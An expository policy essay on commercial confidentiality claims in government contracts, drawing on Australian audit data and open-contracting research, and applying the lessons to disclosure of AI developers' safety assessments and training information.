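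Companies and officials often say that disclosure would damage a business. Australia has unusually good figures on how often they say this, because since 2001 its Senate has required departments to list their larger contracts and identify those with confidentiality provisions. Departments reported such provisions in 24% of the contracts that first year. The share had fallen to 6% (2,391 of 39,223) by 2011, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Confidentiality in government contracts*, and to 4.5% by 2013.

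The auditors also checked a sample of 101 contracts from 2014 that departments had reported as confidential. They found that 80% either broke the official guidance or did not belong on the list, according to the audit as quoted by barnoldlaw (2015), a legal blog. If that sample was typical, about 1% of all the listed contracts had a confidentiality provision that followed the rules (4.5% × 20%). The Mandarin's *Confidentiality claims overstated in half of secret government contracts* describes another year's audit, in which 15% of the contracts marked confidential used the provisions inappropriately and 33% had none.

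The Canberra Times' *Public servants still needlessly secretive about contracts* reports that most of the errors came from misunderstanding the reporting rules, so these figures do not show that officials were hiding things. The auditors judged whether a claim met the guidance, not whether publication would have hurt anyone. The contracts that departments reported as confidential in 2014 made up 13.9% of the total value, far more than their share by number, so secrecy was concentrated in the biggest contracts.

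Evidence of harm is scarce. The Open Contracting Partnership consulted more than 70 experts from over 20 countries and looked for contractors who had suffered because a government published information that the contractor, but not officials, considered sensitive. It found none. The Partnership advocates open contracting, so it may not have looked as hard as an opponent would, and its search left out the most sensitive material, which officials had agreed to withhold. Even in Ukraine, buyers withheld some commercially sensitive information in 85% of open tenders. The finding therefore supports overruling companies' weaker claims of sensitivity, but it is little evidence that publishing everything would be harmless.

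The same report does describe one clear case of harm. Criminals stole more than £1 million from Britain's National Health Service by pretending that a contractor had changed its bank account. They made the request convincing with logos, signatures and reference numbers copied from contract documents online. Officials could have removed the signatures without hiding the price or the terms.

Most countries require evidence of likely harm before officials can withhold commercial information. Open Contracting Partnership's *Diving deeper into commercial confidentiality* explains that courts still disagree about what counts, and that whether a fact is sensitive depends on the case. The Center for Global Development tried to narrow the disagreement by bringing together experts from business, government and civil society, who drew up ten principles for redacting contracts.

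However, officials who test for harm to the supplier, and wait for a supplier to object, could miss cases where publication hurts the buyer. The Partnership lists a contract's unit prices as typically not sensitive, yet unit prices were what the Danish authority published in its experiment. The concrete makers had little reason to complain, because they were earning more.

AI developers have a stronger commercial case for confidentiality than most contractors, since a rival could copy a training method at once. But they currently decide for themselves what would help a competitor, as Anthropic did when it refused to show a parliamentary committee the full METR assessment. Australia's experience suggests that someone else should regularly check a sample of such claims.

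### Content, timing and detail

The risk of leaks depends mostly on what is leaked. A training method or a technique for defeating safeguards can do damage whenever it comes out, though a method's commercial value fades as rivals discover it independently. Developers could therefore withhold methods for a fixed period and have to justify any extension. The Open Contracting Partnership found that governments usually keep sensitive contract information secret for the length of the contract, or for a fairly arbitrary 36 months, which would be a very long time in AI.

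Collusion depends more on how recent and detailed the published records are. Danish builders could have learned roughly what concrete cost from a regional average or last year's prices, without sellers learning which rival had just given a discount. An AI model's safety test results would be much less useful if delayed, since the public needs them before release, but the exact prompts that defeated the model's safeguards can wait until the developer has fixed the problem.

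How candid people are often depends on whether a report names them. Engineers can describe a near miss anonymously and still help other developers, but an anonymous report of serious harm would leave victims and courts with nobody to hold responsible.

Publishing less would do little to prevent altered records, since the record-keeping that employees in the survey evaded was mostly internal. It is more useful to have an independent source, such as the satellite photographs of Peruvian building sites or, for AI, a data centre's own record of how much computing a training run used.
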